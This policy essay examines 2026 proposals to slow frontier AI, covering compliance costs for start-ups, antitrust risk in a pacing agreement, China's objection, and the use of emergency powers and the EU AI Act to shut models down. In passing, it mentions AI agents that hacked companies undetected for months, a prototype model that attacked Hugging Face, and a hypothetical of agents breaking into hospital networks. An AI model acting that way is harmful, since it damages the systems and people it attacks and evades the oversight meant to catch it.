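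Suppose a company has $10 billion in annual revenue, and a safety rule costs it $20 million a year but keeps a newcomer from taking 1 percent of its sales, or $100 million. At a 30 percent profit margin, the rule protects $30 million in profit and leaves the company $10 million ahead. A company's willingness to pay for a safety rule therefore doesn't prove much about its motives.

Writers at free-market think tanks apply the same reasoning to AI. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites Adam Thierer's observation that leading AI companies often write the rules that bind them. The Civitas Institute similarly uses the histories of the telegraph and of drug regulation to warn that regulators can protect incumbents from competition as effectively as mergers can. The Cato Institute's *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) opposes a slowdown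 on broader grounds, arguing that there are better ways to balance the risks without shutting down innovation.

### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Many compliance costs don't depend much on a company's size. A safety report takes roughly as many lawyers and engineers at a start-up as at a large company. If complying with a set of rules costs $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 40 percent.

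Legislators usually respond by setting a threshold. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million from the technology. The table applies that figure to the same hypothetical cost.

| Annual revenue | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | Nothing |
| $499 million | 4% | Nothing |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
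| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The threshold removes the worst of the problem, since a start-up pays nothing in the years when it is most fragile. But a company that grows from $499 million to $500 million in revenue then owes $20 million. If its profit margin is 20 percent, it has to reach about $599 million before it earns as much as it did just below the threshold. It also has to compete against a company for which the same duty is negligible. Legislators could soften this jump by phasing in the duties between, say, $500 million and $2 billion.

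Hosting evaluators, as in Amodei's first proposal, could take a much larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. Twenty evaluators on that salary would cost $8 million a year, which is 0.08 percent of $10 billion in revenue and 16 percent of $50 million. Nobody has proposed that a company with $50 million in revenue should host twenty evaluators, and a sensible rule would let it share a smaller team with other companies.

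In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it. If Anthropic's funders pay the evaluators well, the evaluators depend on the industry. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers working beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Anthropic gives its evaluators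 the right to publish what they find, which makes it harder to bury a bad report. That right doesn't solve the pay problem, but a levy on all frontier companies, collected and spent by a public body, probably would. Amodei had also asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory, so part of Karpf's complaint applies only until they do.

### How a speed limit could lengthen a lead

A limit on AI progress could help leading companies even if compliance cost nothing. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." Whether a limit would protect that advantage depends on its design.

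If a leading company scores 100 on some measure of capability, a newcomer scores 80, and each gains 20 points a year, the newcomer is one year behind.

- If a rule holds everyone to 10 points a year, the newcomer needs two years to reach the leader's present level. The leader's advantage in time has doubled.
- If the rule slows only the company at the frontier, the newcomer draws level after two years, when both score 120.
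- If the rule forbids anyone to go above 110, the leader stops after six months and the newcomer catches up a year later.

The incumbent-advantage objection applies only to the first design. Amodei's second step, which would put "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" at frontier companies, could follow either the first design or the second, depending on whether a company that is catching up counts as a frontier company. Under the second and third designs, the leaders would lose much of what they have built. Critics who say that any slowdown protects incumbents are therefore overstating the case, although incumbents would probably prefer the first design.

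In November Amodei set out a framework for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. Amodei (2026) also concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for the industry works better if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He writes that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, which may well be true, and that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. The strategy is still convenient for Anthropic, because it works best when the company is in first place.

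### The antitrust exemption

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing between competitors, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefit to it. Courts would normally apply the rule of reason to a joint safety standard, but an agreement to release fewer or weaker products looks more like the kind that courts condemn outright.

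Leading AI companies spend heavily to outdo each other, which gives customers better models. If the companies agreed to slow down, each could spend less without losing customers to the others. This would be true of both an honest safety agreement and a cartel, so outsiders would struggle to tell them apart.

Within about a week of Altman's reply, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged victims are people who pay for subscriptions.

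The suit looks weak based on what the executives said that weekend. Companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately, and Altman specifically promised to admit evaluators, which doesn't restrict anything OpenAI sells. A conditional promise is riskier. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way that others could verify. That is close to an offer, and a rival that accepted it might have made an agreement. The Lawfare article argues that such uncertainty discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers should give them clearer protection.

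Most antitrust specialists seem unconvinced that this requires an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of them in November. The Chamber represents business, but it drew the panel from across the political spectrum and published the answers anonymously. The most common view was that Congress should not create an exemption, but that guidance from the agencies would be useful. For instance, the Justice Department can use a business review letter to tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One respondent recalled a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications."

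Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which suggests that Amodei's legal worry was reasonable. The society forbade engineers to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions. The claim that competition will lead companies to build unsafe AI has nearly the same structure. Existing law may therefore allow shared tests and standards more readily than an agreed limit on the speed of development, even if the companies' safety concerns are sincere.

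A speed limit written into law by Congress would answer Ferguson's complaint about collusion, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but it would not answer his complaint about barriers to entry. One of the Chamber's respondents also wanted regulation in advance, but on the grounds that the major developers had shown they lack the incentive to keep AI free of risk. Amodei's November framework moves in the same direction. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but still think it worth working out how safety talks should be run in the meantime.

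An American exemption would also not apply abroad. Constantin points out that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

### Evidence from privacy law and the history of computing

No one has yet measured how a frontier AI law affects competition, so the best evidence comes from other fields. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The paper recorded which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, each of more than 27,000 websites used.

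Soon after the law took effect, the websites cut their use of vendors by about 15 percent. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and market concentration rose by about 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018, the overall changes had faded, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

The study shows that a well-meant rule can help the largest companies even if none of them wrote it. The websites were choosing suppliers under legal risk, and a big name probably seemed safer, an effect that the $20 million example leaves out. A hospital choosing an AI supplier after a new safety law might reason the same way. An exemption for small developers would not help them in that case, and it might even hurt them if customers came to see exempt companies as unchecked. But the GDPR applied to companies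 of nearly every size, whereas most frontier AI proposals cover only a few, and much of the effect found in the study lasted only months.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey draws on economic history in the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025). American antitrust enforcers made IBM sell its software separately from its machines and broke up the telephone company AT&T, which let new companies build the software industry and the internet. Western Europe's more coordinated economies did well at catching up after the Second World War, when governments knew roughly what needed building. They did badly once progress depended on trying many uncertain ideas, and Southern Europe stagnated through the computer revolution.

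This history gives good reason to expect that a protected group of AI companies would innovate less. It doesn't refute Amodei, who wants frontier progress to slow. The disagreement is about which progress would slow. If a few protected companies put less effort into drug discovery and cheap tutoring while still racing to build self-improving AI, the public would suffer the harms of concentration and get few of the safety benefits.

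The AI industry may also become more concentrated without any safety law. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expects it to become less competitive because established companies control the computing infrastructure, data and distribution that newcomers need. Critics of safety rules should compare the rules' effects with that expected decline in competition, rather than with an open market that may not last.

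### Reasons to doubt the objection

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Anthropic opposed it at first, which suggests that leading companies don't see every safety law as protection from competitors. After amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but added that it wasn't certain. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is critical of the industry, describes this as waffling by a company that presents itself as responsive to safety.

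The SB 1047 episode fits poorly with a simple version of the capture theory, but better with a more careful one. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the leaders and spared nearly everyone else. A self-interested leader would oppose such a law and support one that burdened its rivals more. Critics therefore have to examine each law separately, because safety regulation as a category doesn't favor anyone.

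A Lawfare analysis of Amodei's policy views notes that he has also repeatedly argued for lighter requirements on smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. A company that wanted to crush start-ups would have little reason to ask for that. But lighter requirements protect start-ups only while they stay small, and Anthropic has most reason to fear its large rivals.

AlgorithmWatch's writers had argued that companies gain from talking about extinction, and Ferguson made a similar point about regulation. These arguments are reasons to check what the companies say, but a self-serving warning can still be true. Outside investigators had confirmed the Hugging Face breach. Amodei's forecast of a captured internet within a year has no such support, so a skeptic can accept that the breach happened and still doubt the forecast.

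The motive argument also applies to people who reject a slowdown. President Trump rejected one because he wanted to stay ahead of China. Investors, chip makers and companies trying to catch up would all lose money if frontier development slowed. Dismissing the views of everyone with a financial interest would exclude nearly everyone in the dispute.

### China's objection

China's Foreign Ministry called the proposal "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook," according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Ferguson makes a similar complaint about companies. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and promised that pacing would preserve America's lead. His November essay adds that Washington should seek an agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls," which keep China from getting the best chips. Beijing could easily see a plan in which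 both countries slow down but the US keeps the better chips as an attempt to keep China behind permanently.

China, like Anthropic, stands to benefit from the position it takes, because a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down alone. Not all Chinese officials dismissed the danger, however. In the same week, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI threatened the Communist Party, partly through cyberattacks. John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that restrictions would not hold until both governments and the main AI companies negotiated them together. That seems right, so a slowdown designed to lock in an American lead would probably fail even as a safety measure.

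### How the rights groups divided

Digital rights groups had criticized AI companies for years, and the companies now agreed with some of their criticisms. Fight for the Future, an American group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, responded on September 14 with *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, rejected the idea that "self-interested billionaires" should write AI policy but accepted that their technology was dangerous. She wanted strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and prevent more, "without undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players."

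Greer's statement avoids the choice between present and future harms that had divided critics since 2023, but it is hard to turn into law. Strict rules on the most capable models would probably affect some open-weight ones, and any strict rules cost small companies proportionally more. Even a legislator who agreed with all of her aims would have to decide which came first.

More than 60 civil society organizations and experts went much further than the companies and called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Amodei rejects this option. He calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits.

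A moratorium on new frontier models is hard to dismiss as a favor to Anthropic, whose business depends on selling better models every few months. But existing models would stay on sale, so the companies with the best ones when the moratorium began would keep their customers, and no newcomer could overtake them by building something better. Supporters could reduce that advantage by making the leaders license their existing models to competitors, or by letting other companies catch up to those models under supervision. They would also need inspectors to find hidden training runs around the world, and civil-liberties groups have objected to much milder monitoring.

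## Calls to declare a national emergency over AI, autumn 2026

A campaign group can't impose a moratorium on frontier AI, so it has to persuade a government to. In 2023 The New Republic, an American political magazine, published an essay calling for the president to take partial control of AI companies by declaring a national emergency. In the autumn of 2026 California's governor proposed a power to shut down models in an emergency, and Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Nobody had used an emergency power, although some headlines suggested otherwise.

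### The 2023 plan for a real declaration

The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* starts from an estimate of a 5 percent chance that AI will exterminate humanity. It calls the signers of the March 2023 open letter naive for asking companies to pause, because the profit motive makes stopping impossible. When Albert Einstein worried about a German atomic bomb in 1939, he wrote to President Roosevelt.

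Under the plan, the president would declare an emergency and put government-paid directors on the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors. The directors couldn't vote, but they could read every internal document about AI development and would have "some say" in keeping projects consistent with national security. They would report regularly to the president, who would pass the reports to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless the directors found continuing dangers and the defense secretary reviewed their findings.

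Most of this is milder than the licensing plans of 2024, but the legal argument for it is weak. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the case in which Justice Jackson warned about kindling emergencies, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The essay answers that steel mills were not developing a threat to the state. But the court asked where Truman's authority came from, which doesn't depend on what a factory makes. The essay's better point is that the directors would mainly collect information and leave the owners in possession, though "some say" over projects goes further than collecting information.

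The essay suggests that if the Supreme Court ruled against the plan, a president could ignore the decision in a true emergency, as Abraham Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861. This suggestion strongly supports the case against emergency power, because the expiry date and the reports to Congress would do little to limit a president who could also ignore the judges who enforce them.

### What California and Sanders did

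California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, six days after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI. The order cites agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and people who had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI. It gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. The agency had to consider auditors based inside AI labs, independent checks of companies' safety reports, a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report, and a frontier-model kill switch that outsiders would test regularly.

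Newsom's order asks for advice and does not declare a state of emergency or suspend any law. He did use California's emergency law for Covid-19 in March 2020, and that state of emergency lasted almost three years. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that Newsom was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

The order had asked whether companies should have to build a kill switch, but the recommendations went further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, the state should also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of this is law, but Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the governor-elect plans to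 work on it with the legislature from January.

The digital rights group EFF responded to the September order the same day. In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) welcomed it as the start of a needed dialogue, but wrote that the most immediate problems "are not about sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence" and pointed to biased algorithms that already affect decisions such as hiring. They are right about the order's priorities, since all four of its questions to the agency concern frontier models or the companies that build them. But "sci-fi" is a poor description of the hacking that the order cites, because that hacking had already happened that summer.

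In a speech on December 2, Sanders said that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress" (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Only the president can formally declare a national emergency, so the speech had no legal effect, and no vote followed.

Sen. Bernie Sanders wants a statute. His *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in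 January.

The speech has all four parts described in securitization theory: a speaker, an audience, a threat to humanity and a measure that would have seemed extraordinary a few years ago. The audience may be partly persuaded. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sanders pointed to the midterms, when voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers. Those votes are weaker evidence, because people can oppose a data center over noise or electricity bills without worrying about superintelligence.

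But the speech calls for a permanent ban through ordinary legislation. A president who declares an emergency can use emergency powers that day, without a vote. When Congress considers a ban, committees can hold hearings, opponents can amend or block the bill, and the president can veto it. A permanent ban would be harsher than most emergency orders, but the companies and researchers it binds would first have a chance to defeat it.

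Critics of emergency rule have more reason to object to the pause. According to the announcement, the pause would end when a regulator finishes writing rules, so a slow or hostile regulator could extend it for years by not finishing them. Sanders said he "would rather be safe than sorry," which repeats the precautionary argument without indicating when it would be safe enough to resume.

### The objection that emergencies become normal

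In October, before the California recommendations and the Sanders speech, the libertarian Cato Institute published *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026). Frazier argues that growing concern about catastrophic AI risk threatens to normalize the use of emergency powers by state and federal officials before any emergency occurs.

The argument doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. If senators, governors and company executives all call AI an emergency, a future president who declares one will seem to be catching up with public opinion. Legislators may also write emergency clauses into ordinary bills because nobody wants to vote against preparedness. On November 19, the day after California's recommendations, three House members released an outline of a federal SAFE AI Act that also included emergency authority to stop dangerous models.

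Others have the same worry about emergency powers in general. *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) reports that Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch complained in a speech of a situation in which "everything is an emergency." Law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks that the executive can invoke at will," according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

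This objection mixes two claims. One is that emergency powers, once in use, spread and last. The other is that alarmed talk about AI will lead officials to use them too early. The history of American emergencies provides good evidence for the first claim and much less for the second.

### Fifty years of declared emergencies

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration of national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice. About fifty declarations were in force in 2025. President Carter issued the oldest of them in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and every later president has renewed it.

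As a check on the president, the National Emergencies Act requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but for decades they ignored that duty. At first Congress could end an emergency by a vote that the president couldn't veto. After the Supreme Court ruled votes of this kind unconstitutional in 1983, Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

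The Covid-19 emergency was the only one up to 2025 that Congress clearly succeeded in ending. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* points out that Congress passed a bipartisan resolution to end it despite President Biden's opposition. Biden signed the resolution in April 2023, about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

Declaring an emergency is much easier. Healy's testimony to a Senate committee in May 2024, *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, cited a finding by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, that a president who declares an emergency can use more than 130 standby powers. Most require little more than the president's signature on the declaration.

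However, the number of declarations overstates how far American life departs from normal. Most rest on IEEPA, the law on foreign transactions, and impose sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals. Goitein counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not rest on IEEPA. All five followed sudden events, such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, that at least arguably required immediate action.

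The 2019 border emergency broke the pattern. Unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, and Trump said of the wall, "I didn't need to do this." Congress had repeatedly refused to fund the wall, and he said he declared the emergency to get around that refusal.

That example makes Frazier's warning more specific. A senator can't declare an emergency, so his speech is a small danger in itself. Abuse is more likely if Congress rejects a bill like the one Sanders wants and a later president who agrees with him decides not to wait for Congress. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation predicts something similar in an article that isn't about AI. If Congress does nothing, it expects "far more sweeping unilateral actions by the next Democratic or progressive president."

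The campaign for a climate emergency shows that years of calls for a declaration can fail, and that a later president can use the same power for the opposite aim. In 2021 Sanders and two House Democrats introduced a bill to make President Biden declare a climate emergency, and campaigners kept asking for one throughout his term. He never did. In January 2025, President Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office, partly to speed up the kind of oil and gas projects that climate campaigners wanted to stop. Similarly, if a president declared an AI emergency, the next one might use it to build data centers faster.

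A declaration would also do less than either side seems to expect. Congress wrote most of the standby powers for other problems, and none obviously fits a model that runs in the United States. A 1934 communications law lets the president close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The officials who acted against Anthropic in 2026 used procurement law and export controls, which needed no declaration, so they could do the same thing again even if Congress fixed the National Emergencies Act.

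The record supports Frazier on how long emergencies last and how easily presidents declare them. It is less clear whether talk about AI will cause them. The border is one discouraging precedent, climate policy is one counterexample, and there is no AI case yet.

### Emergency powers for good purposes

In *Emergency Powers for Good*, Berkeley law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos accept that executives have often used emergencies to bypass democracy, but argue that governments can also use emergency powers for good. They propose a test to help courts judge when a measure is acceptable.

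Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell attacked Chachko and Linos's paper in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, published on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Schmidt works for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, and Kimbrell was a critic of President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. They describe the paper's idea as letting presidents abuse emergency powers unlawfully as long as the results are "good," and in their view Chachko and Linos want a benevolent dictator.

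The two professors replied on Notice & Comment that the critics had misunderstood who the test was for. They wrote that it was meant for judges in stable democracies and would add to the existing limits on emergency power. It would apply only where courts actively review emergency measures, other institutions can check the executive, and measures have clear end dates.

The reply answers the charge of dictatorship fairly well. Calling a measure "unlawful" also assumes the conclusion, since a measure that a court has properly reviewed and upheld is not unlawful. But Schmidt and Kimbrell have a point about "good," and it matters a great deal for AI because preventing human extinction is about as good a purpose as anyone could name. If the purpose counted for much, nearly any order against a frontier developer would start with an advantage, even one issued by an official with a grudge.

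Chachko and Linos's framework therefore depends mostly on its conditions, which the United States only partly meets. American emergency declarations have an end date, but presidents routinely postpone it. Courts reviewed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and disagreed about it, but the June order ended before any court ruled on it. The New Republic's plan would fail those conditions outright because it allows a president to ignore the courts. On this reading, the framework is a reason to reform American emergency law before anyone uses it on AI.

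### Four safeguards and an imagined shutdown

Proposals for reform come from left and right. The liberal-leaning Brennan Center published a set in October 2026, and Somin, a libertarian, called many of its recommendations "well-taken" in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power* (2026). The following month, he and Braver argued for short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

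To see what such limits would do, suppose that on March 1 officials discover that agents running on a company's hosted model are breaking into hospital networks. The company can't tell which customers started them. The president declares an emergency, and the government uses some future law to order the company to switch the model off for 30 days.

**Expiry unless Congress approves.** The most common reform proposal would end an emergency unless Congress votes to keep it, whereas today an emergency continues unless Congress stops it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have required approval after 30 days. It passed committees in both houses in December 2024 with only one vote against, but the Americans for Prosperity Foundation wrote in 2026 that nobody had reintroduced it. The Cato Institute recommends requiring approval within 20 days or a similarly short period, and a new vote every year after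 that.

**Rising vote thresholds.** After the attacks of September 11, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman designed a stricter version in his article *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for about two months. Further two-month extensions would need 60 percent of the vote, then 70, then 80 for every extension after that.

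| Rule | When Congress must vote | What happens to the March shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Never, unless it wants to end the emergency | It runs for 30 days |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | After 30 days | It runs for 30 days |
| Cato's proposal | Within 20 days | It ends on March 21 without approval |
| Ackerman's proposal | After two weeks at most | It ends by March 15 without approval |

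The ARTICLE ONE Act would make no difference here, because legislators wrote it for emergencies that last for years. The Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so they ended before even Cato's limit would have taken effect. None of these rules would have applied anyway, because Commerce acted without declaring an emergency. To be useful for AI, a time limit has to cover the shutdown order itself and stop officials from reissuing a lapsed order on the same facts.

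Reversing the default would still change who has to win the argument if the shutdown went on for longer. If all 100 senators vote, this many could force it to end:

- Today: 67, and two-thirds of the House would have to join them to override a veto.
- With simple-majority approval: 51, whatever the House does.
- At Ackerman's 60, 70 and 80 percent stages: 41, then 31, then 21.

By the last stage, 21 senators could switch a dangerous model back on, and an AI company might find it easier to lobby 21 senators than 51. But the rising thresholds in Ackerman's design push a majority that thinks the danger is lasting to pass an ordinary law, which doesn't need 80 votes. That seems right for AI, because a model that is still dangerous after eight months needs a permanent rule.

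A single early vote is a limited check. Three days after September 11, Congress authorized force with only one dissenting vote across both houses, and it set no end date. If hospitals were under attack, members might approve a shutdown just as quickly, without looking at the evidence. The main advantage of Ackerman's approach is that it includes later votes, when people are calmer and know more.

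**Narrow triggers.** Bureau of AI, which writes about AI governance for risk managers, points out that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment, and that the published summaries don't specify what evidence would meet either standard. For the March shutdown, a law could require officials to find that the model is attacking or about to attack systems without their owners' consent, that serious harm is likely, and that nothing milder would stop it in time. The hospital case would easily pass the first two tests. For the third, officials would have to explain why the company couldn't just block the accounts responsible, and they could answer that nobody knows which accounts those are.

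A narrow trigger can miss a danger that nobody predicted. Suppose the agents had attacked nobody, but a tester had shown that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Nobody would know whether an attack was "about to" happen. One solution is to allow a much shorter order, perhaps 72 hours, on weaker evidence, so that officials have time to find out whether the stronger test applies.

Court review needs to be prompt because a 30-day shutdown can easily end before a court rules. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, sets no deadline for the ruling. Once an order ends, judges may dismiss the case because there is nothing left to stop, although they sometimes make exceptions for disputes that are likely to recur and end too quickly to litigate. Under a better schedule for the March shutdown, the government would show its evidence to a judge in private by March 4, and the judge would rule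 by March 8. If the judge was not satisfied, the model would come back after a week, and the company would lose about a quarter of the revenue it would lose in the full shutdown.

Judges know little about AI agents, and some defer heavily to the executive on security. But the judge in this case would have to decide only whether the government had evidence for the three findings, not predict the future of AI. Judges do something similar when they review search warrants. Of the four safeguards, review by a judge and the narrow trigger would matter most in the first 30 days. The two that depend on Congress would matter if officials wanted to continue beyond that.

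### The European alternative

The European Union has tried to avoid the question of emergencies by giving a regulator permanent powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

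If the hospital attacks happened in Europe and the model was on sale there, the Commission could demand documents from the company and test the model itself. If the tests raised serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, it could require the company to reduce that risk. It could also restrict the model's sale or order the company to withdraw it. A company that refused could face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

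The Commission could act without anyone declaring an emergency, so officials would have less reason to exaggerate a danger. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision, but in an urgent case the Commission can act immediately and hear the company as soon as possible afterward. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The result could be much the same as the American shutdown, but the company would have known in advance who could order it and on what grounds.

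The Commission's powers never expire, so they may not reassure someone who worries about emergency powers lasting too long. Deciding what is "serious and substantiated" still takes judgment, and the Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine, much as the homeland security secretary would under the AI Kill Switch Act. An economist who fears for small developers might well prefer a bad month under an emergency order to decades of supervision by the Commission.

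The act also has gaps where an emergency is most likely to start. It doesn't apply to national security, so it would not have helped in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The main model that attacked Hugging Face in July was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Commission would probably have struggled to use these powers against it.
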